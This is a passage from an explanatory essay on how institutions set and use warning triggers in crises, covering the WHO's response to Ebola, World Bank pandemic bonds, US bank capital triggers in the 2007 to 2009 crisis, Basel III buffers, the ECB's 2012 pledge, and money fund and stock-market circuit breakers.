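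Stocking's panel also recommended an intermediate level of alert. She told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that a PHEIC was "very much a yes or no thing" and that waiting for one meant acting too late. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* instead proposes changing the criteria, so that a country's need for outside help carries more weight than its current case count. That would have favoured an earlier alarm in 2014, because three very poor countries were struggling while case counts were still small.

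### Did the criticism of 2009 cause the hesitation of 2014?

Many accounts of the Ebola delay blame the false alarm of 2009. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the overreaction sped up the WHO's retreat from active disease control, and that this retreat led to the hesitation over Ebola. *Learning from Ebola Virus* notes that critics had accused Chan of alarmism. Waiting for stronger evidence would be a natural response to that experience.

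But Chan was willing to raise the alarm over other diseases. In May 2014, three months before the Ebola declaration, she declared a PHEIC over polio. She also convened the Emergency Committee to discuss MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) counts nine such meetings by mid-2015, none of which led to a declaration. She held none on Ebola before August 2014, although she could have used one to draw attention to the outbreak without declaring an emergency.

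Honigsbaum quotes emails in which WHO officials gave other reasons for waiting. Keiji Fukuda, a senior official, warned in June that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. His colleague Sylvie Briand thought it could hurt them without helping to fight the disease. Her concern about harm was reasonable, because almost a quarter of the WHO's members later imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not recommended.

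Experts outside the WHO made the same mistake, even though memories of 2009 were not inhibiting them. Pierre Rollin of the CDC came back from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. The roughly two dozen known outbreaks before then had caused only about 2,200 infections in total, and most had died out. Honigsbaum argues that specialists had stopped seeing Ebola as a global threat and had come to see it as a neglected tropical disease that they could contain with basic hygiene.

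The criticism of 2009 may have made Chan more cautious, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that it did. False data, misplaced confidence and fear of harming the affected countries explain most of the delay. The stronger link between the two episodes is that governments ignored the 2011 recommendations.

### Pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to make some of this judgement automatic. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest, paid largely by Germany and Japan, and would lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met conditions fixed in advance. The World Bank would then pass that money to poor countries.

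For Ebola, the insurance would pay only if 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, at least 250 people had died, at least 20 of them in a second country, and cases were still increasing. Investors wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate or dispute, and strict conditions kept the interest down. The conditions also fitted the previous epidemic, which would have met both death thresholds by 30 June 2014, with 99 deaths reported in Sierra Leone and 65 in Liberia, more than five weeks before Chan's declaration.

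The next large epidemic was an Ebola outbreak that stayed almost entirely within the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It began in August 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people before it ended in June 2020. Only a handful of people died in neighbouring Uganda, too few to trigger a payout from the World Bank's insurance. A separate World Bank cash fund, which officials could use at their discretion, provided about $61 million. The WHO's Emergency Committee also focused on spread across borders. It advised three times against declaring a PHEIC and changed its mind only in July 2019, after a case in Goma, a large city next to Rwanda. More than 1,600 people had died by then.

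The bonds paid out $196 million for 64 countries in April 2020, when COVID-19 had already killed more than 130,000 people worldwide. The 12-week wait did the most damage. In that time, cases growing at the pace of Ebola in mid-2014 would have increased about sevenfold. Cases doubling every three days would have doubled 28 times, turning one case into about 270 million if nothing slowed the spread. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

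### How common are false alarms?

The 1976 and 2009 cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often officials overreact. Steffen Foss Hansen, Joel Tickner and a colleague looked for better evidence by collecting 88 cases from environmental and health policy that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk was not real. The table shows the verdicts that Hansen and Tickner list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

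| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

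Their figures do not support so broad a conclusion. The 88 cases are complaints, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, and not a sample of regulatory decisions. The standard of proof also keeps the count of false alarms low, because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers also labelled some risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes.

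The comparison with missed warnings is even weaker, because editors and advisers chose those cases for the series in which Hansen and Tickner's chapter appeared, as the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) explains. The chapter calls false alarms "few and far between" compared with cases in which governments ignored a danger, but neither the collection of false alarms nor the collection of missed warnings can show how often either error occurs.

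Under the cost-benefit rule, a low rate of false alarms may mean that regulators are waiting too long, so it would not prove that they judge risks well. Hansen and Tickner suspect something similar, because American and European procedures make it hard to restrict anything quickly. Although they count the swine flu decision among their four genuine false alarms, they doubt that it was an overreaction, given what scientists knew in March 1976.

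## Automatic triggers in US bank supervision and the crisis of 2007 to 2009

In 1991, Congress set conditions that would force American bank regulators to act, even against their own inclination, much as the World Bank later set conditions for its pandemic bonds to pay out. As a bank's capital fell below specified levels, regulators had to take required steps, ending in closure. Capital is a bank's assets minus its debts, which is the amount the bank can lose before it becomes insolvent. The financial crisis that began in 2007 tested these triggers on hundreds of banks.

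### How financial trouble spreads

A bank lends for years at a time but promises to repay depositors on demand. Suppose it has $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in loans, and owes depositors $95 billion, which leaves $5 billion of capital. If depositors want more than $10 billion back, the bank has to sell loans, and in a hurry it might get only 80 cents on the dollar. At that price, if depositors withdrew $30 billion, the bank would have to sell $25 billion of loans for $20 billion, and the $5 billion loss would wipe out its capital. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others, even if the loans are sound.

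Falling prices can also force sales without a run. If a firm with $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital loses 2% on its assets, it has $98 billion of assets and $3 billion of capital. To restore its capital to 5% of assets, it must raise new capital or sell $38 billion of assets. Those sales lower prices further, so other firms that own similar assets lose money and may have to sell too.

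Shared exposures spread fear as well as losses. In 2007 banks around the world held securities backed by American mortgages. Lenders could not tell which banks held the worst securities, so many pulled back from lending to any of these banks.

A central bank can stop a run by acting as lender of last resort. If it lends the bank in the example $20 billion against its loans, the bank can repay depositors without selling anything at a loss. In 1873 Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, gave the classic advice to lend freely in a panic, at a high interest rate and against good collateral. Such lending works for a solvent bank that is short of cash. But a panic makes it hard to tell whether a bank is solvent, because its assets may cover its debts at normal prices but not at panic prices.

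Banks that expect to be saved may take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s the threat of a run helped make bank managers extremely conservative. Deposit insurance weakens that threat because insured depositors have little reason to care how their bank uses their money, so regulators have to restrain the bank instead.

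### How the savings bank crisis led to the 1991 law

In the 1980s, regulators often failed to close insolvent American savings banks, or thrifts. The thrifts had made long-term mortgage loans at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than those mortgages earned, and hundreds were soon insolvent. Closing them all would have cost more than their insurance fund held, so regulators loosened the accounting rules and let many stay open.

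The owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose. They would keep the profits if a risky loan succeeded, while the insurance fund would bear the losses if the loan failed. Many thrifts grew quickly and lent to speculative property projects. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Regulators were also hesitant with commercial banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with bankers. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and recommended a "tripwire system" to make them do so.

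Congress enacted such a system later that year. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) describes it as a response to weak oversight in the 1980s. The law, now in U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* (2020), aims to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund. It sorts banks into five categories. The table gives the percentage thresholds that applied during the crisis.

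| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | Bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 | Bank must submit a plan to restore capital, stop paying dividends and limit its growth |
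| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 | Regulator must also impose measures such as a share sale, a merger or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, while total capital also includes items such as some long-term debt. Risk weighting counts safe assets, such as government bonds, at less than their full value. A bank has to pass all three tests, so one with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalised. The lowest category instead applies when tangible equity, a strict measure of shareholders' money, is 2% of assets or less. A regulator can delay closing such a bank only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees that another course would serve the law's purpose better.

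This was a much stronger precommitment than the law on animal drugs, which let the FDA avoid withdrawing a drug by never making a formal finding. Bank regulators had to respond to ratios that banks reported every quarter. But Congress made only capital a mandatory trigger. A companion section on management, pay and loan quality let regulators act but did not require them to, and they seldom used it.

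### What the triggers achieved after 2007

Very few banks failed in the years before the crisis, so the law had hardly been tested. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010, and that 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories. Of the 299 that entered them and did not fail, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

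All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had not gone through the process. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fund's balance fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to minus $20.8 billion at the end of 2009.

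The law may still have been useful despite these results. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, GAO could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both groups also operated under the same law, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without it. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and regulators said the law helped state officials close banks despite pressure to spare them. The law probably did more to prevent a repeat of the 1980s, when insolvent thrifts stayed open for years, than to rescue banks already in trouble.

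The triggers' main weakness was that they depended on capital, which falls late. When a borrower stops paying, the bank first records the loan as overdue. It later sets aside money for the expected loss, which reduces its earnings, and its capital shrinks only when losses exceed earnings. A manager who is slow to admit losses can delay this further. The Treasury's inspector general found that in 2008 a regulator had let IndyMac, a large thrift, backdate an $18 million payment from its parent company so that it still appeared well capitalised. IndyMac failed two months after the payment.

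Banks often had little time left once their capital fell below the threshold. Nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or less in the lowest categories. Of the 270 banks that entered the process and failed, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first triggered it. The trigger was too close to insolvency to give banks enough time to find new investors, especially in a recession, when many other banks are looking for them too.

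GAO found earlier signals in the same banks' accounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in overdue and other problem loans raised the chance of failure within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. Banks that concentrated their lending in one sector were also more likely to fail. GAO combined several such measures in a statistical model and applied it to data from early 2008. The model's average estimate of the chance of failure within a year was 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the law, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

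Supervisors had noticed many of the problems themselves. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before failure, and those banks had joined it a median of 631 days before failing. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28% none until their last 90. As with farm antibiotics, most of the response lag was in the decision stage.

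The watch-list figures cover only banks that failed, so they do not show how many watched banks survived. A trigger based on GAO's model would also have raised many false alarms. If banks each have a 20% chance of failing within a year, about four in five will survive the year. Under the cost-benefit rule, restricting such a bank is still worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of the loss it would avert. Stopping dividends or rapid growth could meet that test much more easily than closing the bank.

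GAO recommended that regulators consider additional, earlier triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted to modify the system. The regulators' inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the law properly, but that the sudden downturn and the law's reliance on capital had limited its effect (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). But one bankers' group warned GAO that strict capital thresholds make a recession worse by preventing banks from using their reserves. International regulators nevertheless raised capital requirements in the later Basel III reforms.

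### The firms that the law did not cover

The triggers applied only to banks and thrifts with insured deposits. They did not cover the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which relied heavily on short-term loans from other financial firms, or the insurer AIG, which had sold guarantees against defaults on mortgage securities. They also did not cover money market funds, which many investors treated like bank accounts but which had neither deposit insurance nor capital requirements. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a separate regulator with its own capital rules.

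Extending the law to investment banks might not have helped. Shortly before it failed, Lehman reported about $28 billion of capital and $600 billion of assets, a ratio of 4.7%. By that measure alone, it would have counted as adequately capitalised.

Capital triggers also failed to detect runs on firms that the law did cover. Washington Mutual, the country's largest thrift, was one of the 25 institutions that failed without first setting off a capital trigger. Depositors withdrew about $16.7 billion in ten days in September 2008, and regulators closed the thrift because it was running out of cash. The law also covered Citigroup's banks, but the government supported them under emergency powers. Some officials told GAO that large banks with too little capital were more likely than small ones to receive help or extra time.

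### Warnings before 2007

Some economists had looked for signals in the whole economy instead of in individual banks. In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, Borio and Lowe (2002), who worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied 34 countries and 38 banking crises between 1970 and 1999. Their main indicator, the credit gap, is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and its long-term trend. If the trend is 100% of GDP and actual credit is 105%, the gap is five percentage points. They calculated each year's trend using only data through that year, as an official at the time would have had to.

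A gap of at least four points signalled 79% of crises within a one-year horizon, and gave a false signal in about 18% of years without a crisis. Because crises are rare, most signals would be false. In 1,000 country-years with 38 crises, the indicator would correctly signal about 30 crises and give over 170 false alarms. Also requiring share prices to be at least 40% above trend reduced the false-signal rate to less than 5%, but the combined indicator caught only 42% of crises. Borio and Lowe also counted a signal as correct if it first appeared in the year of the crisis, which might be too late to act on.

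Other models had similar problems. *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England paper, reports that up to 90% of its model's predictions of banking crises for 1981 to 2005 were wrong. But Borio and Lowe's approach passed a fairer test on later data. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009) found that indicators of this kind had been reasonably successful at signalling trouble in several countries, including the United States. They worked less well where banks had made their risky investments abroad, because a credit boom in one country can cause losses in another.

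Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a different kind of warning in August 2005 at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The conference was on the legacy of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. Rajan pointed out that investment managers earned more when they outperformed their rivals. This encouraged them to take hidden risks, such as selling guarantees against default, that paid well in most years but could occasionally cause huge losses. It also encouraged them to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else is unlikely to be blamed.

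Credit default swaps, a common form of such guarantees, had grown from about 5% of bank lending to the private sector in 2001 to over 30% in 2004, doubling roughly every 14 months. Banks also kept some of the riskiest parts of the loans they sold and relied on easy trading to protect themselves. Rajan worried that this might leave them unable to supply cash to others in a crisis. He saw a greater, though still small, chance of a "catastrophic meltdown".

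Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, replied the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which trusted private interest and technological change to strengthen the financial system. Rajan could not settle the argument, and admitted that nobody would know how serious the danger was until a large enough shock tested the system. In his speech, he gave an early warning but no threshold for action.

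### Why the IMF missed the danger

The IMF, Rajan's employer, did not adopt his warning. It monitors its members' economies and is supposed to alert them to risks. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the IMF had given few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007. It had largely endorsed financial practices in the United States and Britain, and had left rich countries out of an exercise it created after the Asian crisis of the 1990s to identify vulnerable economies. One of its regular reports mentioned some of the risks, but only in general terms and alongside an optimistic outlook.

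The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, borrowing by financial firms and household debt, so missing data was not a core reason for the failure. Most believed that a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely and that markets would discipline banks. They deferred to central banks that had more economists and better access to bank data. They also worried about a different danger, a sudden fall in the dollar.

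The way the IMF was organised made these errors harder to correct. Departments rarely shared information, and in one survey almost half of the staff working on particular countries said they seldom or never used the report that discussed financial risks. Several senior officials thought voicing strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career". The evaluators found little sign that direct pressure from governments had been decisive, but staff often censored themselves. The evaluators acknowledged that their ranking of these causes was subjective, and they were judging with hindsight. Still, the IMF (2011) broadly endorsed their recommendations and repeated its earlier admission that it had not warned early or pointedly enough.

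### The response from August 2007 to October 2008

American house prices peaked in 2006. By mid-2007 many subprime borrowers, who had weak credit records, were failing to repay their mortgages. The main events of the crisis then took place over fourteen months.

| Date | Event | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2007 | BNP Paribas, a French bank, freezes three funds with American mortgage investments | European Central Bank lends banks about €95 billion that day |
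| 14 September 2007 | Depositors run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender | Government guarantees deposits three days later and nationalises the bank in February |
| 12 December 2007 | Banks remain reluctant to lend to one another | Fed announces auctions of loans to banks |
| 14–16 March 2008 | Bear Stearns runs out of cash | Fed provides emergency loans, and JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy the firm |
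| 7 September 2008 | Losses mount at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Government takes control of both |
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | Officials provide no rescue |
| 16 September 2008 | AIG runs short of cash, and investors flee a large money market fund | Fed agrees to lend AIG up to $85 billion |
| 29 September 2008 | House of Representatives rejects a $700 billion rescue fund | Congress passes a revised bill on 3 October |
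| 14 October 2008 | Lending between banks remains severely disrupted | Treasury announces plans to invest up to $250 billion in banks |

Recognising the problem took longest. In March 2007 Fed chairman Ben Bernanke, whose early work had dealt with the value of waiting, told Congress that the damage from subprime lending seemed likely to be contained. Central banks responded within hours when markets froze that August, but for the next year they mostly treated the trouble as a shortage of cash. Many large banks kept paying dividends while their losses grew. Even on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed left its main interest rate unchanged.

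Lack of legal authority caused other delays. The Fed could lend to nonbank firms only in unusual and urgent circumstances and against satisfactory collateral. The Treasury could not invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until Congress passed a law in July 2008, and it needed another law before it could buy shares in banks. No agency could take over and wind down a failing investment bank as the FDIC could with an ordinary bank.

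Getting approval from Congress also took time. In April 2008 Treasury staff drafted "Break the Glass", an emergency plan for supporting banks, but did not expect Congress to approve it until conditions became much worse. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for the $700 billion only after Lehman failed. American share prices fell by almost 9% on the day the House rejected the first bill, and Congress passed a revised one four days later. Banks received the first money on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

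Chatham House argues that governments could act quickly in 2008 because they already had central banks, finance ministries and emergency powers, though it notes that critics dispute how well the response worked. Its argument fits the weeks after Lehman's failure better than the year before, when the same institutions had not yet accepted that banks needed capital.

### Could the Fed have rescued Lehman?

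According to Ball, Bernanke said in 2009 that Lehman's collateral fell well short of the loan it needed, and in 2010 that the Fed could not have saved the firm without breaking the law.

After four years examining the evidence, the Johns Hopkins economist Laurence Ball concluded in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the Fed had the authority to rescue Lehman, and that doubts about this authority were not why officials let the firm fail. He found no record that they had assessed whether Lehman's collateral was adequate. In his account, Paulson made the main decision, although he had no legal power over the Fed's lending. Ball's explanation is that rescues were politically unpopular after Bear Stearns and that officials underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. Other motives suggested in ProMarket include concern about moral hazard and hostility towards Lehman among officials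 who had worked for its competitors.

The economics blog Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that policymakers could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. On Lehman's own figures, overvaluing its assets by just 5% would have been enough to hide insolvency, and nobody could value them that precisely when few buyers were willing to trade. Whether the Fed had "satisfactory" collateral was therefore partly a matter of judgement.

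Ball's evidence seriously weakens the claim that the law left officials no choice, since they seem not to have done the assessment needed to support it. It is much less certain that a loan to Lehman would have prevented the worst of the crisis. Lehman would still have owned its bad investments, and AIG and Washington Mutual had large mortgage losses of their own. A loan could have given officials time to arrange a sale or an orderly closure, but they would still have needed capital for other banks from Congress, which had not yet seen a large firm collapse.

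## Buffers, withdrawal limits and faster bank runs from 2010 to 2026

American capital triggers worked poorly after 2007 because a bank's capital falls late, often only months before the bank fails. Regulators therefore looked for ways to strengthen banks before trouble started. In December 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, published Basel III, an agreement that is now a model for some AI governance proposals. It included the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom and can use in a crisis.

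### How the countercyclical buffer works

The buffer's main purpose is to keep banks lending when losses arrive. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) treats any slowing of a credit boom as a side benefit. Each country's authority sets the buffer, normally between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The authority gives banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately.

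To help authorities choose a level, the Committee adopted Borio and Lowe's credit gap, which is credit to households and non-financial firms as a percentage of GDP, minus its long-term trend. A standard statistical filter calculates the trend, giving more weight to recent years. If G is the gap in percentage points, the guide gives a buffer B, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, of

B = 0 when G is 2 or less,

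B = 2.5 × (G − 2) / 8 when G is between 2 and 10,

B = 2.5 when G is 10 or more.

In the first quarter of 2006, for example, British credit was £1,708 billion and GDP £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3%. The trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points. The guide gives a buffer of 2.5 × (6.2 − 2) / 8, or about 1.3%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed about £1.3 billion more capital.

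The British gap first passed two points in the third quarter of 2004 and reached ten in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, the full 2.5% would have come into force in the third quarter of 2007, just as depositors ran on Northern Rock. Banks would already have held most of it, so the guide would have been early enough, but only just.

It would also have been too small. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites Bank of England analysis that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

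### How well the credit gap predicts crises

The 2010 guidance lists the gap before 24 banking crises. The table below counts how many times the gap's yearly average exceeded two points, the guide's threshold for starting a buffer.

| Type of crisis | Number | Gap above 2 three years before | Gap above 2 one year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Other, with domestic causes | 9 | 7 | 7 |
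| Caused by exposures abroad | 6 | 2 | 3 |

This looks better than Borio and Lowe's results, but the Committee chose the thresholds of two and ten partly because they fitted these same crises, so the real test will be future ones. The guide also missed the crises of 2007 and 2008 in Germany, Switzerland and Japan, whose banks had lost money abroad. In Germany the gap was more than 11 points below zero in the year before the crisis. The guide had signalled a crisis there in the late 1990s. No full crisis followed, but German banks came under severe strain a few years later.

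The gap is a poor guide to when to lower a buffer. In early 2009, with British banks in deep trouble, the UK gap rose from 19 to 24 points in one quarter, partly because GDP was falling. An authority that followed the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks most needed to use it. The Committee therefore told authorities to use their own judgement alongside the guide, so the gap serves as an early warning but does not set the buffer automatically. The ECB (2019) calls this approach "guided discretion".

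Economists still disagree about how much weight the gap deserves. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, studied a sample of EU countries and found that the gap was not always the best guide to how much capital banks would need to cover loan losses.

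### From rare use to a permanent buffer

Authorities seldom used the buffer in its first decade. When COVID-19 arrived, only about a dozen countries and territories, nearly all in Europe, had a buffer above zero. Credit in many countries had grown slowly since 2008, and the earlier boom had pushed the trend so high that the gap stayed negative for years. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1% in 2018 even though the British gap was far below zero.

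That decision proved useful in the pandemic, which regulators could not have predicted from a credit gap. On 11 March 2020 the Bank cut the buffer to zero so that banks could keep lending. Britain, Sweden and Hong Kong could all release capital this way, but most countries had nothing to release.

More authorities then decided to keep a buffer even when risks seemed normal. By November 2024 at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted this "positive neutral" approach or were introducing it, with rates between 0.5% and 2%. The authorities wanted capital they could release after any kind of shock, and doubted they would recognise a credit boom in time. Hong Kong had to change its law first, because the old version allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive.

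With a permanent buffer, the capital is already in place when a shock comes, so no time is lost detecting the threat, deciding to respond and giving banks a year's notice. In exchange, banks and perhaps their borrowers bear a modest cost every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. Whether the buffer is worthwhile depends on how much the extra capital costs, and economists' estimates vary widely.

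### The European Central Bank's unused pledge

In the summer of 2012 a promise from the European Central Bank (ECB) stopped a panic among investors who feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro. Their fear was partly self-fulfilling, as in a bank run. If a government's debt equals a year's GDP, a rise in its interest rate from 3% to 7% eventually raises its annual interest bill from 3% to 7% of GDP, so a loss of confidence can by itself make the debt unaffordable. In late July Spain's ten-year borrowing cost passed 7.5%.

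The ECB had bought about €220 billion of government bonds since 2010, but it had presented the purchases as limited and temporary, so investors had reason to sell before the purchases ended. On 26 July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, said that within its mandate the ECB would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". In September the bank said it could buy bonds with one to three years left to run, with no preset limit, from any euro country that accepted a rescue programme and its conditions.

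No country applied, and the ECB never bought a bond under the scheme. Spain's ten-year rate had still fallen below 6% by mid-September. The economists Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza later estimated that the announcements lowered two-year rates in Spain and Italy by about two percentage points and hardly changed those in Germany and France. Euro-area leaders had also agreed in June to create a common bank supervisor, which may have helped, but the timing of the fall in rates suggests that the pledge was the main cause.

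The pledge was credible because the ECB can create as many euros as it needs. Investors who expect the ECB to buy without limit have little reason to sell before others do, and if nobody sells, the ECB never has to buy. A similar promise would not stop a virus, because a virus spreads regardless of what people expect.

Jens Weidmann, president of Germany's central bank, voted against the scheme. He argued that it came close to printing money for governments, which EU treaties forbid, and that it would weaken the pressure on them to reform. Germany's constitutional court shared many of his legal doubts in 2014, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the scheme in 2015 and the German court accepted this a year later. A team led by the economist Viral Acharya found that some weak banks used their gains on government bonds to keep lending to failing firms. The ECB also never had to decide what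 to do if a large country took its help and then broke the conditions. It could have stopped buying that country's bonds and restarted the panic, or kept buying and shown that the conditions meant little.

### Withdrawal limits at US money market funds

American regulators had the opposite experience with a rule meant to prevent runs on money market funds. These funds held $4.3 trillion at the end of 2019, according to *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2022). About 28% of that was in "prime" funds, which make short-term loans to banks and companies and had suffered a run in 2008.

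The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded to that run in two steps (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). From 2010, funds had to keep at least 30% of their assets in forms they could turn into cash within a week. From October 2016, a prime fund that fell below 30% could charge investors a fee of up to 2% for withdrawing, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, which is known as a gate.

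Each fund published its weekly liquidity every day, so investors could see how close it was to the threshold. A fund with $10 billion of assets, $4 billion of them liquid, reaches the 30% threshold after paying out $1.43 billion from its liquid assets, about 14% of the total. A fund that starts at 35% reaches it after paying out only 7%. Anyone who withdraws before that point gets all their money at once, while anyone who waits may have to pay a fee or be unable to withdraw, so investors have more reason to leave as a fund nears the threshold.

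Four economists, three of them at the Federal Reserve, had described this danger in 2014 in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*. They used a mathematical model to show that the mere possibility of a gate could start a run that would not otherwise have happened.

In March 2020 institutional prime funds, whose investors are mainly companies and other large organisations, lost about 30% of their assets, roughly $100 billion, in two weeks. Only one fund is known to have fallen below the 30% liquidity threshold, and none imposed a fee or a gate. On 18 March the Fed announced that it would lend banks money to buy assets from the funds, and withdrawals soon slowed.

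Li, Li and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that the restrictions had made the run worse. According to their VoxEU column, quoted by Crane Data, they compared the withdrawals of 2020 with those of 2008 and 2011, when there were no such restrictions. Investors might flee a fund that is short of cash under any rules, but if low liquidity drives withdrawals much more strongly once a threshold exists, the threshold is the likelier cause. The evidence is still indirect because the pandemic was a different kind of shock, with investors selling almost everything for cash. In the column, they say only that the restrictions "might have exacerbated" the run.

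The SEC found the case strong enough to abolish the gates in July 2023, along with the link between fees and the 30% threshold. It also raised the required weekly liquidity to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. Investors still have some reason to leave the day before a fee, but the fee reflects the cost of selling assets, and they no longer risk being locked in for two weeks. Several managers closed or converted their institutional prime funds before the new fee took effect in October 2024.

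### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading after a large price move, to give investors time to think. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7% it would stop for the rest of the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell far enough to reach both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, and when trading resumed after the pause, the loss reached 7% within a couple of minutes. The market had been open for less than half an hour in total that day. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

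As with the money funds, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before prices reached the threshold. The two thresholds were also very close together and well within the range of recent price swings. American exchanges use thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day. In March 2020, falls in American share prices triggered the 7% pause on four days but never reached 13%.

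The circuit breaker did not cause the whole fall. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, and the CSI 300 lost about a fifth of its value in January even though the rule was gone for most of the month. The rule probably did speed up the selling on those two days. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues used a theoretical model to show that a circuit breaker can lower prices and make them more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

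Investors can anticipate withdrawal gates and circuit breakers, and escape them by withdrawing or selling first. The bank-capital triggers of 1991 largely avoided this problem because their penalties fell on owners and managers, who could not leave quickly.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

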